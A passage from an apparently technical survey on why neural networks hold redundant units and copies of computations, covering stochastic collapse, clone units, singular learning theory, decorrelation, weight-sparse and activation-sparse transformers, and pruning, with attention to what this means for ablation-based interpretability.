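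Real gradient noise varies in size with direction, and in this example it would vanish at the exact fit. Theory supports a similar effect under less artificial conditions. Chen and colleagues cite proofs by Blanc and colleagues and by Damian and colleagues that random errors in the labels steer gradient descent towards solutions with a smaller trace. But they also cite HaoChen and colleagues, who found that noise biases training towards particular minima when its size depends on the weights, but not when it is uniform. The trace therefore measures how fragile a solution is better than it predicts where training will end up.

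### Stochastic collapse

Chen and colleagues argue that gradient noise makes networks simpler. They start from invariant sets, which are sets of weight values that gradient descent can't leave once it enters them, whatever the batches, batch size or learning rate.

One kind of invariant set contains the networks in which a particular unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. With most common activation functions, such a unit outputs zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Its incoming weights get none either, because its outgoing weights are zero. Another kind contains the networks in which two particular units of the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights and so receive identical updates. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 units has 100 sets of the first kind and 4,950 of the second, one for each pair of units.

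This explains why training can't leave an invariant set. Training can also approach one, because the noise gets weaker near the set. Suppose each step multiplies the difference between two similar units by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The difference averaged over all runs stays the same, but in a single run, one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 0.75, and five of each multiply it by about 0.24. In most runs the units become more alike, while a few runs with large differences keep the average up.

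Noise can make two units converge even when reducing the loss pushes them apart. If a step on the loss increases the difference between them by 10%, and a noise step multiplies the squared difference by 0.75, the two steps together multiply the squared difference by 1.1² × 0.75 ≈ 0.91, so the units still tend to converge.

For a single weight $\theta$ with an invariant set at zero, Chen and colleagues prove that training is attracted to the set if

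$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0$$

Here $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at zero, and $D$ is the noise strength, which is proportional to $\eta/B$. When the curvature is negative, the loss pushes the weight away from zero. The noise term is never negative, so enough noise can hold the weight at a local maximum of the loss. For networks with many weights, the paper proves only a sufficient condition for collapse.

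In one simulation, a weight's loss had minima at about ±1.22 and a peak at zero. With a noise amplitude of 0.1, the weight stayed near one of the minima. With an amplitude of 2.5, well above the predicted threshold of 1.73, it collapsed to zero.

In a two-layer linear network, the weights that would represent a pattern shrink to zero if the pattern's strength in the data is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$, where $\zeta$ is the amplitude of the noise. A pathway that forms after another has removed most of the error also gets little signal, so noise of this kind could eliminate it. Chen and colleagues conjecture that, on average, the noise affects the linear model in the same way as weight decay with coefficient $\eta\zeta^2/2$.

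### Collapse in image networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, because ReLU may have additional invariant sets that would complicate the count. They left out units whose incoming and outgoing weights were less than 10% of the largest in the layer. They then grouped the remaining units by the similarity of their weights and counted each group as one independent unit.

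Several layers contained large groups of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. In the VGG network, the share of independent units fell sharply where the layer width doubled from 256 to 512 channels, as expected if much of the extra width had collapsed.

Chen and colleagues may have grouped units more loosely than they describe. They call two units identical if their weights differed by less than 10% of their size, but their distance formula uses squared differences. If they applied a threshold of 0.1 to that formula, as their appendix suggests, two units of equal size could differ by up to 32% and still count as identical. Some groups may therefore contain near-copies that do slightly different things.

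In another experiment, they trained both networks at a learning rate of 0.1 for 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps before lowering the rate to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by step 10,000, but networks that spent longer at the high rate had fewer independent units when the rate dropped and reached higher test accuracy afterwards.

These results don't isolate the effect of gradient noise, because the learning rate also determines how fast weight decay acts. All the runs used a weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum, which carries over part of each update to the next. With those settings, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss halves about every 1,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and about every 14,000 steps at 0.01. At the higher learning rate, weight decay would more quickly shrink unused units and any differences between units that the loss doesn't maintain.

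Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate avoids this problem. If the ratio $\eta/B$ controlled the collapse, smaller batches should have left fewer independent units, just as higher learning rates did. But Chen and colleagues report that batch size had complex effects on the number of independent units, which surprised them.

Clearer support came from assigning random wrong labels to some of the images in each batch while keeping the learning rate fixed. More label noise led to more collapse. But wrong labels also weaken the average signal, since an image of a cat is then labelled "cat" less often. The weaker signal and the added noise both favour collapse, so this experiment doesn't separate their effects either.

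Identical units with identical outgoing weights correspond to $b = 0$ in the duplicated layer described at the start. They are linearly redundant and contribute equally to the output, so removing one unit from a group of five removes a fifth of the group's contribution. Removing a vanished unit changes almost nothing. However, a layer of 512 units that form 100 groups has only about 100 distinct units. Collapse could therefore make a network more tolerant of losing single units while reducing the number of different ways it can do a task. Chen and colleagues compared weights instead of ablating units, so their counts don't show how much tolerance the networks gained.

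### Shared noise and independent noise

Whether gradient noise preserves or separates duplicates depends on whether both copies receive the same noise. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) trained a network and then built a wider version in which every unit had exact clones. When they continued training, the clones stayed together under both ordinary gradient descent on batches and Adam, although the researchers note that weight decay can break some of the symmetries involved.

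Adding independent random noise to the gradients separated the clones. In fully connected networks, a single step with noise equal to 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start the separation, and stronger noise generally made it faster. Vision transformers also left the cloned state after a small disturbance but didn't move far from it.

Ordinary gradient noise changes two clones identically because they process the same batch. The added noise used a different random number for each weight, which made the clones diverge. Dropout also separated them by sometimes switching off only one. Yvinec and colleagues found extra duplicates in networks with dropout, but this doesn't conflict with these results, because the units they merged were only similar until rounding made them identical.

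The distinction also weakens the case for natural dropout, because the curvature calculation assumed that every weight moves independently. For three-factor pathways, the calculated value falls from 3 for one pathway to 2.38 for two clones with independent jitter, but rises to 4.76 if both clones receive exactly the same jitter. Two pathways are then more fragile than one, because their errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Real gradient noise would be most similar in the closest copies, because they respond to the same examples in the same way.

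Joudaki and colleagues also prove that two units can stay duplicates without having identical weights. Suppose two clones in one layer feed two units in the next. One unit weights its inputs by 0.9 and 0.1, and the other by 0.1 and 0.9. If both clones have activation 3, both units receive a total input of 3. Gradient descent preserves this duplication too, under certain conditions on the sums of the weights. The activity-based test for linear redundancy would detect it, but comparing weights, as Chen and colleagues did, would not.

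### Degeneracy and error correction

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics, offers a different reason to expect robust solutions. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and updates those probabilities as data arrive, rather than following a gradient. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, it favours those with more nearby settings that fit almost as well. In this theory, a solution is degenerate if its parameters can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss.

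With $n$ data points, the cost that decides between regions of parameter space is approximately

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how little room there is to change the parameters around a solution without raising the loss much. A single parameter $w$ contributes ½ to $\lambda$ if the loss rises from its minimum as $w^2$, but only ¼ if it rises as $w^4$. For example, $w^2$ stays below 0.0001 only when $w$ is within 0.01 of zero, while $w^4$ stays below that level anywhere within 0.1 of zero.

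*Simple versus Short*, an informal note on this theory, argues that Bayesian learning can favour programs that correct their own errors. The programs are codes for a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, and each symbol in the code has some probability $w$ of being misread. Allowing errors turns a discrete set of programs into a continuous space, so we can ask how much room each program has around it.

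Suppose a single misreading always gives the wrong answer. The probability of a wrong answer is then proportional to $w$, and in this set-up the loss grows with the square of that probability, as $w^2$. Now suppose the machine runs the calculation three times and takes a majority vote. It fails only if at least two runs go wrong, which happens with probability

$$3w^2(1-w) + w^3 = 3w^2 - 2w^3$$

At $w = 0.01$, this is about 0.0003 instead of 0.01. The loss now grows as $w^4$, so the parameter contributes ¼ to the learning coefficient instead of ½. With enough data, Bayesian learning gives the program that votes a higher posterior probability, other things being equal.

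Everything else usually isn't equal, because voting needs extra code. If correction gives a benefit of ¼ for each protected symbol and each symbol of the voting code carries a penalty of ½, voting helps overall only if it protects more than twice as many symbols as it adds. The voting code can also make errors of its own.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, prove a more general bound. If a machine tolerates any combination of up to $C$ errors from a set of $d_J$ possible ones, then the learning coefficient for those errors satisfies

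$$\lambda_J \le \frac{d_J}{2(C+1)}$$

The bound applies only when no other errors can occur. Murfet and Troiani point out that a machine can't correct an error in its last step, and that majority voting may work only if the voting mechanism is protected. They make no claim about what happens when every kind of error is possible.

Their worked example also shows that degeneracy doesn't require redundancy. A small machine checks whether a string contains the letter A. Its code allows 30 kinds of error, and on the six strings tested, with two steps of running time, 24 of them never change the answer when they occur alone, though some pairs of them do. Tolerating those 24 errors gives a bound of 6, compared with 12 without any tolerance. The machine has no second copy of anything. Many of the errors are harmless because they affect instructions that the machine doesn't use on those strings, much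 like prunable units that are idle.

Under this argument, copies that simply add their outputs also have no advantage. In the pathway example, the loss rises as the square of the error in the total output, so the learning coefficient is ½ no matter how many pathways contribute to that output. A small error in one pathway always changes the sum. Error correction requires something like a vote or the saturated unit described at the start. Mueller thought such mechanisms were less common in neural networks than simple addition.

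It is uncertain whether any of this applies to trained networks. *Simple versus Short* says that the relation between Bayesian learning and neural network training isn't understood, and that nobody knows whether training favours error correction. It describes backup heads as only a good candidate for error correction. Murfet and Troiani add that the geometry depends on how the errors are introduced. In a neural network, the closest equivalent to a small chance of misreading is a small change in a weight, and a network that tolerates such changes may still fail when a whole attention head is removed.

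### Experiments that vary the training method

If gradient noise strongly affected redundancy, changing the batch size or learning rate should change the number of redundant units. Casper and colleagues tested this in three of their image classifiers, and neither prunability nor linear redundancy changed noticeably.

However, their description indicates that they multiplied the batch size and the learning rate by the same factor, which ranged from ¼ to 4. This would have kept $\eta/B$ constant, so a theory in which that ratio sets the noise scale also predicts no change. The result shows that redundancy depends little on step size when the noise scale is fixed, but it can't rule out an effect of the noise.

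The choice of optimizer had a more noticeable effect. In small networks trained on artificial data with 10,000 inputs, prunability was similar under all the optimizers, but linear redundancy varied and was highest under stochastic gradient descent without momentum. At a fixed learning rate, momentum increases the noise scale by making the effective steps larger. If the learning rates were the same, the least noisy of these methods would have produced the most redundancy, the opposite of what stochastic collapse predicts. This is only weak evidence against collapse, because the best learning rate may have differed between optimizers.

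A better test would vary the batch size while keeping the learning rate and number of updates fixed, with no weight decay. Researchers would then ablate units, singly and in groups, in networks with similar loss. They would also count distinct units, since collapse could make a network more tolerant of single removals while leaving fewer alternatives. A separate set of runs would add independent noise to each unit's gradient to test whether it separates duplicates that shared noise preserves.

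Training on all the data at every step would show whether redundancy can arise without gradient noise. It did in the simple pathway models, where two-factor pathways shared the output.

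## Training for less redundancy and what it costs

If training leaves duplicates in place because the loss doesn't penalize them, a different kind of training might remove them. Interpretability researchers would gain the most. Ablating an attention head would show what it does if no other component could take over its function and hide the damage. Facts should also be easier to edit in a network that stores each of them once, and one editing method did work slightly better on BERT models trained without dropout. For developers, removing duplicates would free memory and computing time for other uses.

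Making ablation more informative can conflict with keeping a network small. When units share work, each carries a little of many features, and a network that gives every feature its own unit needs more units.

### Five kinds of cost

Whether a network can lose its redundancy without predicting worse depends on what the comparison keeps equal. One option is to compare the loss of networks of equal size, but size can mean all the weights or only the nonzero ones. For example, a network with 100 million weights, 99% of them zero, may predict better than an ordinary network with 1 million weights but worse than one with 100 million. Reducing redundancy would then seem to worsen predictions if size counts all the weights, but not if it counts only the nonzero ones.

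Comparing the loss at equal training compute can change the answer again, because standard hardware usually takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. A lean network may also need more steps to reach the same final loss, as the transformers with one working induction head did. But it might generalize better to new data, even with a higher training loss.

Fifth, a network trained to be less redundant tolerates damage less well, including the mild damage from quantization. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because ablation becomes more informative only if removing a component does more harm.

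### Decorrelating units

DeCov, which Cogswell and colleagues proposed in 2015 to reduce overfitting, penalizes units in the same layer whose activities rise and fall together. If $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of units $i$ and $j$ over a batch, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{DeCov}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

Two uncorrelated units add nothing to the penalty, and two exact copies with variance 1 add 1. But a network can avoid most of this penalty without changing what its units represent. Halving every activation divides the covariances by 4 and the penalty by 16, and the next layer can compensate by doubling its weights. The penalty also applies to units that detect different things that occur together, such as fur and whiskers.

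In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues tested whether DeCov and other training methods change how much of a layer a task needs. They mainly studied the last hidden layer of image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They picked units at random, trained a new linear classifier on those units' activations for a different image task, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. In a 50-layer residual network, a classifier trained on a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

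Different random subsets of the same size gave almost the same accuracy, so the useful information wasn't concentrated in a few special units. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy. They measure it by the share of units that they could discard at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
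| Small vision transformer (ViT S-16) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 18-layer residual network | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 50-layer residual network | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The share of units a network can lose depends heavily on the task. The 50-layer network could lose 90% of its units when distinguishing 37 breeds of pet, but only 20% when distinguishing 102 kinds of flower. Keeping 90% of the original accuracy is also a loose criterion, since a classifier that falls from 95% to 85.5% accuracy makes nearly three times as many errors. The errors were concentrated in a few classes, so the average accuracy understates the harm to those classes.

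Doimo and colleagues had silenced units without retraining anything, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for every subset of units. Their test therefore measures what information the units in a subset carry, not how the original network would behave without the others. For example, removing one unit from the duplicated layer with $b = 100$ caused a large error in its output, but a new classifier could recover the right answer from the remaining units.

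Nanda and colleagues then pretrained eight networks with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and one with DeCov. They expected both methods to increase diffused redundancy by pushing different parts of a layer to be useful by themselves, but neither had much effect.

Nanda and colleagues also tested Matryoshka training, which requires the first 8 units to do the task by themselves, then the first 16, the first 32 and so on. After this training, random subsets of the whole layer still supported accurate classifiers, and choosing the first units instead helped only when the subset was very small. They also compared which images produce similar activations in a subset and in the full layer. By this measure, random subsets resembled the full layer much less than they did after standard training.

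Width had a clearer effect. Diffused redundancy decreased in networks with narrower final layers, and a network with 8 final units needed over 90% of them, which means all eight. Training on a larger set of images increased diffused redundancy, as did training on images altered to fool the network. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the property may be inevitable in wide layers. That goes further than their evidence on decorrelation, which comes from one network with one penalty strength.

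### Why uncorrelated units can still be dispensable

Even reducing a decorrelation penalty to zero would not make each unit necessary. Suppose a layer has 100 units with variance 1, and the network needs only a label, +1 or −1, from them. Each unit has a correlation of 0.1 with the label and none with any other unit, and the label is exactly a tenth of the units' sum. The DeCov penalty is zero. If one unit is missing, a tenth of the remaining sum is 0.99 times the label, with a typical error of 0.1, so its sign is practically always right. If a random half of the units are missing, and the part of the units' activity that is uncorrelated with the label is normally distributed, the sign is still right 84% of the time.

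Small correlations between units allow much more redundancy. Suppose each of 100 units has activity equal to 0.3 times the label plus independent noise with variance 1. Any two units then have a correlation of only 0.08, and one unit alone identifies the label 62% of the time. All 100 together identify it 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for a random 50 and 91% for a random 20.

Decorrelation limits how much any two units share, but many units can still contribute to the same answer. Covariance can also miss nonlinear dependence. If one unit's activity is symmetric around zero and a second unit's activity is the square of the first's, the two are uncorrelated even though the first determines the second.

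### Weight-sparse transformers

Limiting the connections between units restricts how many units can take part in a computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They reduced the number of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model that spreads a concept over many units uses up connections it needs elsewhere.

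They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) with the same pretraining loss.

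Some of that difference arises because they measured size mainly by the number of connections. Ten units that read from 10 coordinates of the residual stream have 100 connections in a dense model, but might have only 10 in a sparse one. A circuit with fewer connections doesn't necessarily have fewer copies of a computation.

The ablations are more direct evidence. When the researchers removed a task's circuit and left the rest of the sparse model intact, performance on the task collapsed, so nothing outside the circuit could adequately replace it, at least on these tasks. The circuits could be very small. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two MLP units detect the opening quotation mark and its type, and one attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

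In another circuit, which counts nested brackets, attention layers 2 and 3 wrote highly correlated outputs to the same coordinate of the residual stream. Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004, but replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 2 could therefore supply over 80% of what layer 3 added there, even in a model with few connections to spare.

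Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. Much of the difference comes from hardware. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying dense blocks of numbers but about 60 trillion on other arithmetic, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into dense blocks. Training also has to calculate gradients for the zero weights, because any of them might become large enough to keep. Leo Gao, in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, accepts the extra compute because sparse weights guarantee that parts of the model interact through few connections.

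Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, because training could select from more possible connections. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. They found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

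They tried to avoid this drawback by leaving a dense model unchanged and training a sparse one to imitate it, with learned maps between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This method could help researchers understand a dense model, but it doesn't reduce the model's redundancy.

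### Circuits that look leaner than the model

Searching for the smallest circuit can also hide redundancy. Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks involving pronouns. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

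Drori then used the same search on a nonsense task, in which a sentence with a male name had to end in "is" and one with a female name in "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of the answers right. The sensible version of the task took about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The nonsense rule would not have helped the model during training, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

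Normalization explains how a small circuit can replace a larger group of contributors. Suppose ten nodes each write 1 along the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream has length 20 at right angles to it. The normalized score is $10/\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2} = 0.447$. If pruning leaves only one of those nodes and shrinks the rest of the stream to 2, the score is $1/\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}$, which is also 0.447. The pruned model gives the same answer with the same confidence, but the explanation now omits nine of the ten contributors. When Drori kept the scaling factors at their values in the intact model, the search needed much larger circuits.

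The search could also find a circuit that uses a different method from the intact model's. Drori pruned one model 100 times on sentences where a pronoun had to match the first of two people, who were always of opposite sex. A circuit can solve these sentences by using the first person's sex or by reversing the second person's. On sentences with two people of the same sex, where only the first method works, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, while many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero.

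Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training has failed. It is still unknown whether the 16-fold difference would hold under a stricter search. Dense models may also need fewer units per task than researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary MLP units as with features extracted with separate tools.

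Ablating single weights avoids the search for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one nonzero MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25%.

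Rules passed the strictest version of this test for 15% of the weights in the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. The figures were 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. Ablation revealed more in the sparse models, which is what interpretability researchers want from them. Removing one weight also tended to do more harm in the sparse models, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have fewer copies of each computation. If a model does the same work with 2% of the weights, each weight does 50 times as much on average, even if the model still computes everything twice.

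### Sparse activations

Another approach keeps all the connections but lets only a few units be active at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on short children's stories. In each MLP block, only the $K$ most active units kept their activation at any position, and the rest output zero. The researchers trained 35 models, with seven widths and five settings for $K$, including no limit. The final loss was approximately

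$$L \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of units per MLP block divided by the width of the residual stream. Reducing the number of active units from 64 to 8 raises this loss by about 3%, and making the block about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase.

The disadvantage was larger in comparison with a model that had no limit on active units. The main sparse model, which had 8,192 units per block with 8 active at a time, needed eight times as many units to match the loss of an unrestricted model with 1,024. Having only 8 active units saves less computation than it might seem to, because the model has to calculate the input to all 8,192 before it can pick the top 8. That calculation alone takes about four times as many multiplications as the whole unrestricted block.

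In return, the units were much easier to understand. A language model described what each of 100 random units responded to, then used only that description to predict which new passages would activate the unit. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the unrestricted model with equal loss. Guessing would give 50%. An unrestricted model with 8,192 units per block reached only 67%, so the extra width explains little of the improvement.

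Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small circuits. In a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all other MLP units off, an 11-unit circuit kept at least 95% of that probability. Removing those 11 units from the intact model reduced the probability to about 0.2, while removing 11 random units hardly changed it. The remaining 0.2 could come from other units that support "eat", or from "eat" being a common word in such stories.

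Another experiment suggests one reason dense networks tolerate ablation so well. The researchers trained a dense block of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse blocks of 8,192. Each sparse unit corresponded mainly to about 20 dense units, and each dense unit drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. Removing one dense unit might therefore remove only roughly a twentieth of each of about 150 features. The network could tolerate this loss even if it had no spare capacity. Giving every feature its own unit would require many more units.

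None of these studies on decorrelation and sparsity measured self-repair. Nanda and colleagues tested subsets of units for the information they carried. The studies of sparse models removed whole circuits or single weights and recorded the total effect, without separating the direct effect from the response of later components. The freezing test that Gong and colleagues used on the name movers could measure self-repair in a sparse and a dense model with equal loss. If sparse training removes backups, freezing the later components should make less difference in the sparse model.

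### Pruning and starting small

Pruning gives the best-known evidence that less redundant networks can work. The merging method of Yvinec and colleagues removed about 85% of a residual network's parameters without lowering its accuracy. But the network was first trained at full size, so the result shows only that a smaller network can represent the solution, not that training could have found it at that size.

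The lottery ticket experiments came closer to testing whether a sparse network could learn a task directly. Frankle and Carbin trained a full network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values, and repeated the process. In small image classifiers, subnetworks with less than a fifth of the original weights matched the full network's accuracy after training, but not when they started from new random weights. A sparse network could learn the task directly, but only from a starting point that the researchers had found by training the large network several times.

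Selecting which parts of a network to keep can be a form of training. Drori cites earlier work in which researchers got good results on image tasks by choosing which weights to keep in a network with random weights. So a pruned network that works doesn't prove that the original network contained a separate working copy of the solution.

*The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Evci et al., 2020) found that sparse residual networks trained from scratch on ImageNet ended up clearly worse than equally sparse ones made by pruning. The loss fell steadily along a straight path from the starting weights to the better solution, but gradient descent did not reach that solution.

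Gao and colleagues also found that starting dense and removing weights gradually helped substantially when training weight-sparse language models. But in some runs they removed most of the weights within the first few steps and reached a similar final loss, so a long dense phase may not always be necessary.

Starting with fewer units or heads is the simplest way to leave no room for copies. This worked, at least for diffused redundancy, in Nanda and colleagues' networks with narrow final layers. But smaller networks learn more slowly, as with the single induction head, and often generalize worse. In the image classifiers that Doimo and colleagues studied, test error kept falling as the layers got wider.

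### Why removing copies might be free

The argument that reducing redundancy should not hurt performance assumes that the redundant units are exact copies. Merging two copies leaves the output unchanged and frees a unit to learn something else, which should lower the loss. For training to achieve this, the network must also be able to use the freed capacity, and gradient descent must find the less redundant solution.

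Most copies aren't exact. Averaging near-copies whose errors are partly independent reduces the loss, and two features that identify the same images may fail on different ones. Even when merging two copies raises the loss only slightly, the increases from many mergers can add up. Replacing attention layer 3's signal in the bracket circuit raised the loss by 0.0007. Forty such replacements would raise it by about 0.03 if their effects added, which is as much as attention residuals lowered it in one of the experiments described earlier.

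A network can reuse freed capacity only if it has something useful left to learn. An image classifier that already fits all its training images gets almost no gradient towards anything new, so removing its redundant copies makes it smaller but not better. Language models always have errors left to reduce, but a freed unit doesn't necessarily learn to reduce them. Many units in the weight-sparse models stopped activating, and Korznikov and colleagues had to give inactive units new random weights every 1,000 steps to bring them back into use. In a dense network, removing copies may not free any whole units. If each unit helps represent 150 features, it still represents the other 149 after the extra copies of one are removed.

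The argument also depends on less redundancy not hurting generalization. Bi and colleagues argue that generalization is best at an intermediate level, because too little dependence between variables loses the structure of the data and too much makes the variables collapse into one another. They report this pattern in masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. But they meant these experiments to illustrate their theory, and they measured statistical dependence, so the best level they found is little guide to how many backups a network should have.

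Gradient descent makes it hard to train a network with little redundancy, because extra copies of a computation speed up learning and sparse networks often train poorly from scratch. Training a redundant network and then pruning it avoids this problem. The pruned network uses less memory and may run faster, but training it takes at least as much computation as before.

Pruning might also remove backups with little harm to performance. A method that deletes the least important components first would remove a completely dormant backup early, without changing the loss. But GPT-2 small's backup heads also do work in the intact model, so deleting them would reduce its ordinary performance as well as its ability to repair itself.
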